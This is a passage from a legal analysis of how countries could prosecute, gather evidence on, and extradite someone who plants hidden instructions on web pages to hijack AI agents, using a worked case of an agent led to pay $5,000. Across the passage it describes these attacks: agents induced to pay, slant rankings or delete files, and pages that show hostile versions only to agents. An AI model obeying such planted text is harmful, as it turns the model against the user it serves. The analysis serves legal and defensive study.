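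The committee of states that oversees the Budapest Convention has been studying these questions since January 2025. Its AI working group had to consider offences "committed against and by means of AI systems" and whether current criminal law applies to them, according to the Council of Europe's *Working group on artificial intelligence Terms of Reference* (2026). The Council of Europe's *T-CY Working Group on artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the group's research questions, which include criminal intent, negligence and gaps in the Convention. In June 2026 the committee extended the group's mandate to the end of October and asked for the final study at its meeting on October 12 and 13, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026).

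The study does not appear to be public. In late November, the Council of Europe's *Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* web page still offered only the group's terms of reference. The committee's position on planted instructions is therefore unknown, but a Council of Europe summary of a June 2025 conference described the Convention's offences as "likely to be applicable" to a range of situations involving AI. The terms of reference mention guidance notes as a possible result. The committee adopted such notes on botnets, new forms of malware and spam in 2013 and 2014, according to the Council of Europe's *T-CY Plenaries*. A similar note could explain how Article 8 applies to an agent without changing the treaty.

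Governments have had little experience with such cases. When a different Council of Europe committee asked member states about AI and criminal liability, half of those that replied reported investigations or court cases, and almost 80 percent of the offences involved sexual deepfakes or child abuse material. People commit those crimes using AI, whereas in the worked case the user's AI agent is the target.

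### Harms that may fit no offence

In the survey by Khodayari and colleagues, far more instructions promoted something than sought secrets. Suppose the page in B told the agent only to rank one supplier first. The user reads a slanted report, but nothing has left the account, no files have changed, and the attacker has learned nothing.

US fraud law protects money and property, and in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) the Supreme Court held that a person's right to the information needed for an economic decision is not property under the wire fraud statute. A user who gets a biased ranking but buys nothing has lost only that kind of information.

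If the user does buy from the promoted supplier, planting the instructions may be fraud. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Court held that obtaining a contract through a material lie can be wire fraud even if the defendant did not mean to cause any economic loss. So a page that invents safety certificates to get an agent to order goods could be fraudulent, even if the goods are worth their price. But the instruction "always recommend this shop" contains no false statement about the shop. The job candidate in David C's example, who hid text in his CV, may also have told no lie about his qualifications. Consumer protection or unfair competition law may apply to a business that does this, but these are usually civil matters.

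Khanna would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that "exceeds authorized access" includes cases where someone compels an authorized system to act outside its user's objectives. That would settle the worked case, but it might also make the promotional page and the CV federal crimes. Advertisers and search optimisers have long tried to influence ranking software, mostly without breaking the law. An amendment limited to payments, disclosure of private data and damage would cover only the serious cases.

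### Proving intent, and pages that nobody obeyed

All these offences require some form of guilty knowledge or intent. Kilovaty suggests that the wording of a prompt can reveal it, for example when the prompt ends in a string of symbols that serves only to defeat a model's restrictions. A planted payment link is stronger evidence, since someone has to own the account that receives the money. Hiding the text proves less than it seems to, because people who are only defending their own sites do it too. The person who planted the text may also claim to have been running an experiment, as Google thought one site owner was.

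Most planted instructions fail, so the law on incomplete crimes would be important if police investigated them. US law punishes attempts to commit any of the three hacking offences. Prosecutors must show that the defendant intended the crime and took a substantial step towards it, and publishing a working page with a payment link would probably be enough. Wire fraud does not require an attempt charge, because the offence is complete once the schemer sends a communication to carry out the scheme, even if nobody pays.

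In Britain, fraud is complete when the attacker makes the false representation, and the access offence is complete when the attacker, with the necessary intent, causes a computer to perform a function. Uploading the page to a server might be enough for the access offence. German law punishes attempted computer fraud but not an attempt at the access offence in section 202a. Similarly, the Budapest Convention generally requires its parties to punish attempts at fraud and interference, though they may enter a reservation, but does not require them to punish attempted illegal access. The UN convention makes punishing attempts optional.

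A charge of attempt would let police act on a page like the one Sewani found before anyone lost money. They would still have to find out who wrote it, and no victim would be asking them to investigate.

### Site owners who plant injections to keep AI systems out

Many people who plant instructions are site owners who only want to stop automated copying or detect bots. They seek neither money nor access to anyone's account, so they lack the dishonest aim that fraud requires in all three countries and both treaties.

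The interference offences distinguish these page owners from criminals less clearly. An owner who adds a line asking AI systems not to summarise a page is only making a request, and it would be hard to call the result damage. But an owner who adds a line that makes the system return random numbers is deliberately spoiling someone else's output. Read literally, section 3 of the British Act could cover this, because the owner means to impair the operation of a program on another person's computer without their consent. The owner would argue that a visitor who copies a page accepts whatever it contains, and a prosecution over a few lines of nonsense seems very unlikely.

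A good motive would not excuse a hidden instruction to delete the visitor's files. A site's owner may refuse to serve a page to a crawler, but has no general right to destroy data on the computer running the crawler. The visitor could also be an agent that is reading the page aloud to a blind user and has access to that user's documents.

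## Which countries may prosecute?

In the worked case, countries A and D could almost certainly apply their criminal law to the attacker, B probably could, and E has an arguable claim. C, the registrar's country, has little basis for one. Under the leading judgment, which concerned a collision between two ships, international law lets states extend their criminal law well beyond their borders but confines their police to their own territory.

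### The Lotus judgment

On August 2, 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and a court sentenced him to 80 days in prison and a fine. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice.

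In *The Case of the S.S. Lotus*, France argued that Turkey could prosecute only if a rule of international law allowed it, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Turkey in 1927, by its president's casting vote. It held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form" in another state's territory unless a specific rule permits it, but has "a wide measure of discretion" to try someone in its own courts for acts committed abroad. Lawyers call the first kind of power jurisdiction to enforce and the second jurisdiction to prescribe.

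Several judges disagreed. *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* argued that a state's criminal law cannot bind anyone outside its territory, and acknowledged only a tendency to make exceptions for offences against the state's own security or credit. Later treaties reversed the result for collisions at sea, and states now usually justify a prosecution by a real connection to the offence rather than by the absence of a prohibition.

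### Connections that justify a prosecution

The most widely accepted ground for prosecution is territory, meaning that the offender committed at least part of the crime inside the country. The effects principle also lets a state prosecute when only the harm occurred there. A state may also prosecute its own nationals for crimes abroad and, more controversially, foreigners who harm its nationals abroad. The protective principle covers foreigners who attack the state itself, for example by forging its currency. Universal jurisdiction requires no connection to the prosecuting state. CADE, a civil society project on internet governance, gives piracy, war crimes and genocide as examples, and online fraud is not in that class.

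National laws define these principles more precisely. German law treats a crime as committed wherever the offender acted and wherever a result that forms part of the offence occurred. English courts may try a fraud if the resulting gain or loss occurred in England or Wales. Either rule would cover a victim in D who lost $5,000 to someone in A.

Article 22 of both the Budapest Convention and the UN Cybercrime Convention requires each party to establish jurisdiction over offences committed in its territory. *Provisions of the draft UN treaty*, a side-by-side comparison from the Council of Europe, shows that the two treaties differ on nationality. The Budapest Convention also requires jurisdiction over a party's own nationals who offend abroad, if the act is a crime where it was committed or took place outside every state's territory, but states may opt out. The UN convention makes jurisdiction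 over nationals optional, along with two grounds that the Budapest text does not mention: offences against a party's nationals and offences against the state itself. Both treaties also allow other grounds under domestic law.

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the Budapest Convention says that a party has territorial jurisdiction if the attacked computer is in its territory, even if the attacker is not. This rule works well for an ordinary break-in, but in the worked case it isn't obvious which computer was attacked.

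### The reach of American law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, part of *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, protects computers outside the United States whose use affects American commerce or communication. *Prosecuting Computer Crimes*, a Justice Department manual, explains that Congress added this wording in 2001 because the earlier definition of a protected computer did not clearly cover attacks from the United States on computers abroad, or attacks that hackers routed from one foreign country to another through American machines.

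Courts have read the wording literally. Orrick's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984 (“CFAA”)* (2018) describes a civil case in which the airline Ryanair sued the travel company Expedia in Washington State. The court held that the Act applied abroad, despite a clause in Ryanair's terms of use that sent disputes to Irish courts. So if D were the United States, the Act could still apply even with the agent's model running on a server in Ireland.

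Wire fraud, the more likely charge, has a narrower reach. A federal appeals court in New York held in 2019 that the statute applies if the defendant's use of American wires was a core component of the scheme. A payment order from an American account would probably qualify, because the attacker planted the instructions to produce that order.

### The Ivanov case

*United States v. Ivanov* shows how far a country's law can reach and what it may take to get hold of the defendant. In early 2000, Online Information Bureau, a company in Vernon, Connecticut, that processed card payments for internet shops, began receiving emails from a stranger who had the passwords to its whole network. Prosecutors said the sender, Aleksey Ivanov, threatened to destroy its systems and asked for about $10,000 to make them secure. He sent the emails through an internet provider in Washington State, but he was in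 Russia the whole time.

Because Russia and the United States had no extradition treaty, the FBI set up a fake security company in Seattle called Invita and invited Ivanov to a job interview. He flew in with a colleague, Vasily Gorshkov, in November 2000. Undercover agents asked the two men to demonstrate their skills on a computer that secretly recorded their keystrokes, then arrested them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested and Indicted for Penetrating U.S. Corporate Computer Networks* (2001) gives Ivanov's age as 20.

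The recorded keystrokes included passwords for the men's servers in Russia. FBI agents used them to log in from the United States and copy the files, and obtained a search warrant only afterwards. Gorshkov asked a federal judge in Seattle to exclude the files from his trial. The judge refused, holding that the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches did not cover a foreigner's property in Russia and that Russian law did not bind the agents. But in 2002, Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the FBI agents for hacking.

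Ivanov argued that American law could not apply to someone sitting in Russia. Judge Alvin Thompson rejected this for two separate reasons in the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Ruling on Motion to Dismiss* of December 6, 2001. One was that the "intended and actual detrimental effects" had occurred in the United States. The access happened in Vernon, where the computers were, however many machines Ivanov had gone through to reach them. He also obtained the data there, because once he had the passwords he controlled it while it was still on the company's computers. It made no difference that he later moved it to Russia.

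The other reason was that Congress had meant the statutes to apply abroad. The hacking law had covered computers used in "interstate or foreign commerce" since 1996, and Thompson reasoned that "foreign" would be superfluous unless it meant international. A Senate report from that year had also raised the problem that hackers were often abroad, citing a 16-year-old in Britain who had broken into an American air force laboratory.

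Ivanov later pleaded guilty. The court sentenced him to 48 months in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Man Sentenced for Hacking into Computers in the United States*.

The charges were unremarkable by the standard of the *Lotus*, and the arrest took place on American soil. The copying is much harder to defend, because the agents were in effect searching computers in Russia without Russia's consent. Article 5 of the UN convention repeats the old rule. The treaty gives no state the right to perform functions in another state's territory that are reserved for the other state's authorities.

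Thompson's ruling only partly helps country D. Ivanov broke into computers in Connecticut and wrote to their owner, so he plainly intended to cause harm there. The attacker in A sent nothing to D and may not know that any victim lives there. The *Lotus* judgment suggests that this does not matter under international law. Turkey had charged Demons with involuntary manslaughter, and neither government claimed that he meant to hurt anyone. An attacker who leaves a trap for agents from anywhere also has little reason to complain if one of them comes from D. Still, a national court that requires *intended* effects, as some of the American decisions Thompson cited do, would have to accept that intending to take money from whoever came along is enough.

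### Where does a hijacked agent act?

In the worked case, the user and the account are in the same country, but they can be in different ones. A user in Germany who pays through PayPal has an account with a company in Luxembourg. That user's agent might come from a provider in California and run on a server in Finland. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists similar candidates for whose law an AI system should follow: the places where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is, and where the affected people are. An AI system may need to choose one set of rules before it acts, but prosecutors don't have to settle on one country, because a crime can take place in several at once.

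For fraud, the country where the account that lost money was held has the strongest claim, because that loss is often part of the offence. The user's country usually has the same claim, or a separate one based on the victim's nationality. If an agent deletes files, Thompson's reasoning favours the country where the files were stored. The country where the provider has its headquarters has the weakest claim because nothing may have happened there, although the provider might count as a victim if it had to refund the user.

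A recent American case shows why the server that runs the model is harder to assess. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an agent that shops for its user. The agent sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon's site, as the appeals court explained in a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). On August 4, 2026, the court held that the user, not Perplexity, was probably accessing Amazon's computers, because the browser on the user's machine communicated with Amazon. It left open whether a provider with more control over its agent might count as the one gaining access.

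Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that agents increasingly run on the provider's own machines. Wu therefore thinks the software's location is a poor test and would ask on whose behalf the agent was acting. The Perplexity case was a civil dispute about who gained access, not about which country's law applied, but whether an agent runs on the user's machine or the provider's also affects where its acts take place. A browser agent sends the payment order from the user's computer in D, while an agent with a virtual computer in a data centre sends it from E. Wu's test would make this difference less important. However, Wu discusses only users and providers, and a hijacked agent acts on behalf of the attacker, which is a good reason to treat its acts as the attacker's wherever they take place.

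### Servers chosen by load balancing

Load balancing makes E's claim look more accidental. A provider with data centres in several countries may send each request to whichever centre has spare capacity. The user and the attacker don't know which country that will be in, and two steps of the same task might run in different countries.

E has a fair argument for jurisdiction under the text of the Budapest Convention, because the injected content took effect on a computer in its territory, where the model read it and produced the order to pay. The explanatory report contains no exception for a computer that handled the task by chance. American law goes further, since Congress wanted to cover foreign attacks that merely passed through the United States. Several leading agent providers are American, so this could give US prosecutors a claim in many cases with no American victim.

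On the other side, the Budapest Convention's drafters considered requiring jurisdiction over offences involving satellites registered in a party's name and decided against it. One reason was that a satellite is often "a mere conduit for a transmission", so the state of registration has no meaningful link to the crime. A server running a model is more than a conduit, because it determines what the agent does. But if software picked the server a fraction of a second earlier, E's link to the crime is about as weak. The Council of Europe report does accept such weak links for the real-time collection of traffic data, where a communication counts as being in a country's territory if it passes through equipment there.

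Fairness to defendants is the strongest reason for caution. Someone who steals $5,000 should expect that to be a crime in E. But someone who plants a line that says "always recommend this shop" may be acting legally in A, B and D, and should not become a criminal because load balancing moved the work from D to E. A sensible rule would let E prosecute on the basis of a load-balanced server only if the act was also a crime where the attacker acted or where the harm occurred, and would require E to give way to a country with a closer connection. Neither treaty contains such a rule.

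The server in B is different because the attacker chose to rent it. Elcomsoft, a Russian software company, sold a program from a server in the United States, and a federal court treated the sales as American conduct. The *Order Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2002) also relied on buyers obtaining copies in the United States, so it does not prove that a server alone would be enough.

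### The result for each country

The table assumes that the attacker is a national of A and the user a national of D.

| Country | Conduct there | Effects there | Nationality | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The attacker wrote and uploaded the instructions, and received the money | The attacker's gain | The attacker's | Very strong |
| B | The attacker published the page from a rented server | None | None | Good |
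| C | The attacker bought a domain name | None | None | Weak |
| D | The user's request, and the payment order if a browser agent sent it | The loss of $5,000 | The victim's | Strong |
| E | The hijacked model read the page and ordered the payment | Misuse of the provider's system | The provider's, if it counts as a victim | Arguable |

None of the five countries could use the protective principle. That would change if the agent worked for a government ministry and the page made the agent hand over state secrets.

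### When several countries want the case

Both treaties deal with overlapping claims through consultation between states. Under the Budapest Convention, parties that claim the same offence must consult, where appropriate, to find the best place to prosecute. According to the Council of Europe report, they may agree on one country or divide the defendants between them. A state may delay or refuse to consult if it thinks consulting could harm its investigation. Under the UN convention, states need only consult "as appropriate" to coordinate their actions, once one of them has learned of another's proceedings. Neither treaty ranks the claims, sets a deadline or names anyone to decide.

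The European Union goes further by requiring member states to contact each other about parallel proceedings. Its agency for judicial cooperation, Eurojust, publishes guidelines on which country should prosecute, based on factors such as where most of the crime or loss occurred, where the suspect is and where the evidence and witnesses are. By these factors, A or D would probably prosecute the worked case. Within the EU, a final judgment in one country also generally prevents a second trial for the same acts in another. Outside such arrangements, defendants often lack this protection. The US Supreme Court confirmed in 2019 that the ban on double jeopardy does not stop one sovereign from prosecuting after another has.

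In practice, the country that holds the suspect has a large advantage. Russia could have prosecuted Ivanov as its national and for what he did on its soil, but that mattered little once he was in an American jail.

### Many small losses

In a case like this one, several countries can usually claim authority, but they lack the power to enforce it. The Council of Europe reached a similar conclusion when it prepared the 2022 Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, which aims to speed up access to electronic evidence abroad. Its *Explanatory Report* (2022) on the protocol quotes an expert group's view that most victims of cybercrime "cannot expect that justice will be served". The parties decided that they needed better ways to obtain evidence, not new offences.

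When each victim loses little, it is quite possible that no country will prosecute, even if many could. If the page in B has one victim in each of thirty countries, all thirty have a claim based on effects, and A and B still have theirs, so 32 countries might be able to prosecute. But the victims' countries lack the power to arrest the attacker, and for each of them an investigation abroad could easily cost more than the loss. A has that power, but no victim there has complained, and its police may never hear of the case.

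The FBI's effort in the Ivanov case doesn't show what police would do for one such victim. It invented a company to catch Ivanov, whose charges included possessing more than ten thousand card and merchant account numbers. The Register (2001) also reported on a separate indictment that accused him of trying to defraud a card processor in California. Few police forces would go to that much effort over a single payment of $5,000.

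National law can treat a scattered crime as more serious by adding its losses together. For some offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, federal prosecutors can reach the $5,000 threshold for a heavier sentence by combining losses from a related course of conduct over one year. Damage to ten or more protected computers also suffices, and these may be abroad. The $5,000 threshold concerns costs such as investigation and repair, so stolen money may not count. Prosecutors would also have to know that the thirty complaints are connected, and the company that received all the payments into one account may be the only one able to tell them.

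## How do investigators get evidence held abroad?

Investigators in country D can get some of the evidence without help from a foreign government. They can copy the attacker's page while it is online, and the victim can give them the agent's transcript. Investigators usually need foreign help to get the hosting provider's records and the name behind the account that received the $5,000. The normal procedure for getting that help has typically taken six months to two years. Faster procedures exist, but each leaves out many countries or much of the evidence.

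### What the attack leaves behind

No single company or person has everything that would prove the worked case.

| Evidence | What it could prove | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The page as the agent saw it | The wording of the planted instructions | The hosting provider in B, and the agent provider in E if it keeps copies |
| The agent's transcript and record of actions | What the user asked for, what the agent read and what it did next | The agent provider in E, and often the user |
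| Server logs and hosting records | Who rented the server, who uploaded the page and when the agent fetched it | The hosting provider in B |
| Domain registration | The name, contact details and payment method of the buyer | The registrar in C |
| Payment trail | Who received the $5,000 | The user's bank in D, and the company that runs the attacker's account |

The payment trail is the best lead to a person. The account holder may be a "money mule", someone who lets criminals use their account for a fee, but police can at least question that person. The name given to the domain registrar is often false. Registrars also removed most customers' names from the public lookup service when the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018, so police now have to ask registrars for them.

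Much of this evidence can disappear before anyone complains. The attacker can delete the hidden line as soon as the money arrives, leaving a page of harmless reviews. On a rented server, the attacker also controls the log of which machines fetched the page. Even honest site owners rarely keep such logs for long. On Debian Linux, for example, the Apache web server deletes them after 14 days by default.

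Agent providers don't keep everything. When OpenAI launched Operator, an early browser agent, in January 2025, it kept deleted conversations and screenshots for up to 90 days. Some providers let business customers opt out of storage. That protects confidential work, but after an attack there may be no record of what the agent read.

Police who visit the page may not see what the agent saw. A site can recognise an agent from technical details of its browser and send the hostile version only to it, as Shaked Zychlinski of the software company JFrog demonstrated in 2025. An investigator with an ordinary browser would then see a harmless page, and a web archive might have saved that same version. The agent provider could have the only surviving copy of the hostile instructions.

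### Proving that the page caused the payment

A defence lawyer could accept that the attacker wrote the page but deny that it caused the $5,000 loss. The agent may have misunderstood the user or obeyed one of the many other pages an agent reads when researching suppliers. American prosecutors could avoid this dispute by charging wire fraud, which is a crime even if nobody pays. But a court would need proof that the page caused the loss to order compensation, and D would need the same proof to claim jurisdiction based on the loss there.

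The strongest proof would be a full transcript in which the agent reads the attacker's account number on the page and then orders a payment to that account, because an agent would be unlikely to come up with the same number by itself. If the page also showed its payment details to people, as the fake software documentation did, a timestamped record of the agent's actions would show whether the user had paid by hand instead.

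Without a transcript, experts could run the agent again on a saved copy of the page. One run would prove little, because a model's output is partly random and an attack that worked once may fail the next time. It would be better if they ran the agent many times with the hidden text and many times without it. If the agent paid in, say, 40 of 100 runs with the text and in none without it, the text would be the obvious explanation.

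The test requires the same model and safeguards, but the provider may have replaced both within months. Asking the agent why it paid can't replace the test, because a model's stated reasons often don't match what influenced its behavior.

### One request through mutual legal assistance

Suppose the police in D want the hosting provider's customer records and a copy of the rented server's disk. An investigator writes a request that states the facts, the offence, the exact data sought and why it matters. A prosecutor or judge approves the request, and a translator puts it into B's language. D's central authority, usually an office in the justice ministry, then sends it to its counterpart in B.

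Officials in B check whether a treaty applies, whether the conduct is a crime in B and whether the case is serious enough to justify the work. They may send the request back with questions. If they accept it, a local prosecutor asks a court for an order under B's own law. If B is the United States, an order for the contents of an account requires probable cause, and foreign police used to a different standard often have to rewrite their request to meet it. The hosting provider then gives the data to the authorities in B, who send it through the same offices.

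In 2014 the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention assessed how its members handled requests for evidence held abroad. It found that replies normally took six to 24 months and that investigators abandoned many requests, along with the investigations that relied on them. A review group appointed by President Obama had estimated in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. The European Commission also used an average of ten months in 2018, when it proposed a faster system. These figures are old and may have changed.

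An investigation may need more than one request. If the hosting provider's records show that the attacker connected through a privacy service in another country, D has to send a new request to that country. Two requests of ten months each, one after the other, take 20 months, and by then the privacy service may have deleted its records.

### Freezing the data and asking the victim

Before sending its full request, D can ask B to order the data preserved under Article 29 of the Budapest Convention. B must then keep the data preserved for at least 60 days and, once the full request arrives, until it decides on that request. For the offences defined in the convention, such as computer-related fraud, B cannot require dual criminality at this stage. If B discovers that a provider in another country carried the attacker's connection, Article 30 requires B to identify that provider to D quickly,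 so D can send a second preservation request early.

These requests can go through the 24/7 network. Each party must have a contact point that police abroad can reach at any hour and that can give advice and arrange preservation. The convention had 82 parties at the end of June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime@CoE Update* (2026). The UN Cybercrime Convention provides for a similar network but is not in force. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reported on December 4 that it had three of the 40 ratifications it needs.

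Preservation only prevents deletion, and D receives little until the full request succeeds. It also comes too late if the log lasted only 14 days and the victim first noticed the loss on a monthly bank statement.

Article 32 is more useful for the agent's side of the case. It lets police open public web pages wherever the server is. Article 32(b) also lets them obtain data stored in another party's territory, without asking its government, if someone with lawful authority to disclose the data voluntarily consents. The victim can therefore log in to the agent provider's service from a police station in D and download the transcript from E. The download may leave out the raw text of the pages or some of the agent's actions, so police would still want the provider's fuller log. If E is the United States, American law allows the provider to release the account's contents with the user's consent.

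The attacker will not consent. In a 2014 guidance note, the convention's committee also considered it unlikely that a service provider could validly consent for its customers. Police in D can still ask the company for data, though it may refuse. American law lets providers voluntarily give foreign police customer details and connection records, but not the contents of accounts.

### The Second Additional Protocol

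The 2022 protocol to the Budapest Convention would let D approach the companies in B and C directly. Article 6 covers requests to registrars for the details of whoever bought a domain name. Article 7 covers orders to service providers for subscriber information, such as a customer's name, address and billing details.

Neither article gives D the power to punish a company that refuses. The UK government's *Second Additional Protocol To The Convention on Cybercrime* (2022), which contains the official text, sets no deadline for registrars. A service provider has 30 days, or longer if the order allows it. If the provider hasn't complied by then, D has to go through B's authorities, usually under Article 8. They should serve the order within 45 days and give the provider at most 20 more days for subscriber information or 45 for traffic data. Traffic data records the source, destination and time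 of a communication. The total of 65 or 90 days is still much shorter than the response times measured in 2014.

The direct routes don't cover the page or the agent's transcript, because both are content. The protocol has a fast procedure for content in emergencies, but only when someone's life or safety is at imminent risk, so a $5,000 theft wouldn't qualify.

The protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force and has four. Serbia and Japan ratified it in 2023, according to eucrim's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*. Hungary followed in February 2026 and Costa Rica on April 15, 2026. The Council of Europe's web page *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*, which had news up to October 2026, still listed four ratifications among 52 signatories.

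A fifth ratification would not help D much at first. The protocol would take effect about three months later, and only between the countries that had ratified it. The United States, where several leading agent providers are based, has signed but not ratified it.

### Agreements under the US CLOUD Act

American law normally forbids American companies from giving the contents of accounts to foreign police without an American court order. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets the US government lift that ban by agreement with countries whose legal protections it considers adequate. The first two agreements, with Britain and Australia, took effect in October 2022 and January 2024. The Act also confirmed that American courts can order a provider within their jurisdiction to produce data it stores abroad. If D were the United States, an American agent provider could not refuse such an order merely because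 its server was in Finland.

Under the British agreement, a judge in England can order an American provider to produce stored content, normally within seven days. It also covers live interception. The agreement applies only to offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. That includes fraud but not the basic access offence in the Computer Misuse Act, which has a two-year maximum. British authorities may not use the agreement to target Americans or anyone in the United States.

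It is hard to tell how well the system works for ordinary fraud. In the first two years, British authorities sent more than 20,000 orders to American providers, but almost all were for interception. American authorities sent 63 to British providers.

### The EU's production and preservation orders

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since August 18, 2026 in every member state except Denmark. A court or prosecutor in one country can send a European Production Order to a provider's legal representative or designated office in another. The provider has 10 days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. A European Preservation Order requires the provider to keep data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30 (Judge-Raza, *EU e-Evidence*, 2026). Unlike the protocol, the regulation covers content and lets states fine providers, with a maximum fine of at least 2 percent of worldwide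 turnover.

The EU's e-evidence regulation covers hosting companies and registrars that have enough connection to the EU, wherever they store the data. It probably also covers an agent provider that keeps users' files and conversations. The regulation covers this kind of business only if storage is a defining part of its service, so a provider that stores almost nothing could argue that it isn't covered. ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026) mentions a 25-megabyte limit on transmissions, which a transcript full of screenshots could easily exceed.

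The larger gap is that the regulation excludes financial services. If all five countries were in the EU, D could get the attacker's hosting and domain records within 10 days, but it would need a different procedure to find out who owned the receiving account. In most of the EU, that procedure is a European Investigation Order, which can take up to 120 days.

American providers may also face EU orders for content that the US Stored Communications Act forbids them to disclose, as Judge-Raza points out. The victim's consent could allow a provider to disclose the agent's transcript, but it would not cover the contents of the attacker's own account at an American company.

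The system is also incomplete, because providers must name someone to receive orders under national laws that many countries have not passed. Eleven had done so by mid-August, according to an overview by the law firm Bird & Bird, published by Conventus Law. Portugal published its law on August 20, and providers there have six months to appoint someone, according to The Portugal Brief's *A New Law Lets Judicial Authorities Anywhere in the EU Demand Data* (2026). *Les magistrats français réclament l'outil européen qui doit accélérer leurs enquêtes numériques* (Loupia, 2026) reports that in September German and Italian judges could use the new orders but French judges could not.

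Lawyers disagree about whether authorities can send orders to providers in countries that have not yet passed the necessary law. Bird & Bird, relying on informal guidance from the European Commission, concludes that they cannot if the missing law has kept the provider from appointing a representative. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) warns that authorities may try anyway, and that ignoring an order might already be a crime in the Netherlands, whose law is not due until early 2027. Bird & Bird's reading fits the regulation better, since an order has to be addressed to a representative, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

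| Route | Data | Deadline | Countries bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation under the Budapest Convention | Any stored data, frozen but not handed over | Data kept for at least 60 days | 82 parties |
| Article 32(b) | Stored data that someone with authority agrees to disclose | None | The same 82 |
| Second Additional Protocol, direct requests | Domain buyers' and subscribers' details | None for registrars, 30 days for service providers | None yet |
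| CLOUD Act agreements | Stored content, traffic and subscriber data, and live interception | Set by the order | The United States with each partner, including Britain and Australia |
| EU production orders | Stored content, traffic and subscriber data | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | 26 EU states, though many lack the necessary laws |

### Objections on privacy and sovereignty

Mutual legal assistance is slow partly because officials in the provider's country examine each request. A direct order goes to the company instead, which has little reason to spend money defending a customer. An editorial in eucrim (2023), a journal of European criminal law, criticized the first drafts of the e-Evidence rules for ignoring how much EU countries differ on what counts as a serious crime and for taking the rule of law for granted.

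The final regulation partly answers this. For content and most traffic data, the offence must be fairly serious, and the issuing authority must usually notify the provider's country. That country can refuse the order on a few grounds, such as a clear breach of fundamental rights. These safeguards don't apply to subscriber data, which authorities may order for any crime. So someone who legally planted the instruction "always recommend this shop" in one country could lose their anonymity because another country treats it as an offence. Authorities must inform the people whose data they obtain, but may delay doing so. Chambers notes that the regulation leaves the form of legal remedies to each member state, and the person would normally have to challenge the order in the country that issued it.

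Giving police quick access to a site owner's name is worth some risk when the site was used to take money, because without it a $5,000 case may not proceed. The argument is weaker when nobody has lost anything, as with site owners who only want to keep AI systems out. It would be sensible to require police to notify the provider's country before identifying these owners.

The Second Additional Protocol limits how long authorities may keep personal data and what they may use it for, and a country can suspend transfers to another that seriously breaks these limits. A country may also demand notice of each order to its service providers, or opt out of Article 7 entirely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, criticised the draft in 2021 for leaving important safeguards optional. But if many countries opt out of Article 7, D will again have to go through their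 governments.

CLOUD Act agreements require independent review of orders and forbid bulk collection. In early 2025, critics doubted that these safeguards were enough after news that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Britain issued that order under its own surveillance law, but members of the US Congress argued that the United States should reconsider its agreement with Britain unless Britain withdrew the order.

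Russia has long cited Article 32(b) as a reason for not joining the Budapest Convention, because it says the article lets foreign police access computers in a country without that country's permission. That objection is weak in the worked case, because the article requires consent and the victims give investigators access to their own accounts. It would be much stronger against the FBI's remote search of servers in Russia in the Ivanov case.

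The EU's orders raise a harder sovereignty problem because they apply wherever the data is stored. A provider has 10 days to object that complying would break the law of a country outside the EU. A court in the country that issued the order then weighs the two countries' interests and can uphold the order despite the conflict.

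## Can the attacker be extradited?

If police in D can identify the attacker, D can ask A to hand that person over for trial. A completed theft of $5,000 would usually meet the legal tests, since nearly every country punishes fraud. A could still refuse, because many countries don't extradite their own citizens, and D may well decide that $5,000 isn't worth the effort of a request. Several suspects in recent cases reached American courts only because they had travelled abroad.

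### How a request proceeds

Suppose investigators have traced the payments to a named person in A. A prosecutor in D files charges and obtains an arrest warrant, and D's government sends A an extradition request that sets out the facts, the offence and the maximum sentence. If the suspect might flee, D can first ask for a provisional arrest, often through Interpol.

Officials in A first look for a legal basis for extradition, which in many countries must be a treaty. The United States has none with Russia, so the FBI had to lure Ivanov to Seattle. A court in A then decides whether the conduct is a crime in both countries and carries a high enough maximum sentence, commonly at least one year. An American judge also requires probable cause, but most European countries don't examine the evidence of guilt when another European country makes the request.

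The court also considers human rights. States bound by the European Convention on Human Rights may not surrender anyone who would face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment. Decode39's *Italy’s Supreme Court prevents China extradition, in historic first* describes a refusal to send a Chinese citizen back to China. The Italian court had not yet published its reasons when the article appeared, but a human rights group connected the decision to a 2022 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. That judgment concerned a man China wanted for telecoms fraud, so people accused of ordinary fraud can rely on this protection too.

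If the court approves the request, a minister often makes the final decision and may still refuse. Under a rule called specialty, D can normally try the suspect after the handover only for the offences that A approved. If A approves extradition for fraud but not for hacking, D has to drop the hacking charge.

The procedure is much simpler inside the European Union. Under the European arrest warrant, judges decide without a minister's involvement, normally within 60 days, and a country cannot refuse merely because the suspect is its citizen. For 32 categories of crime, including fraud and computer-related crime, the court doesn't check whether the act is also a crime in its own country if the maximum sentence in the requesting country is at least three years.

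### What the two cybercrime treaties require

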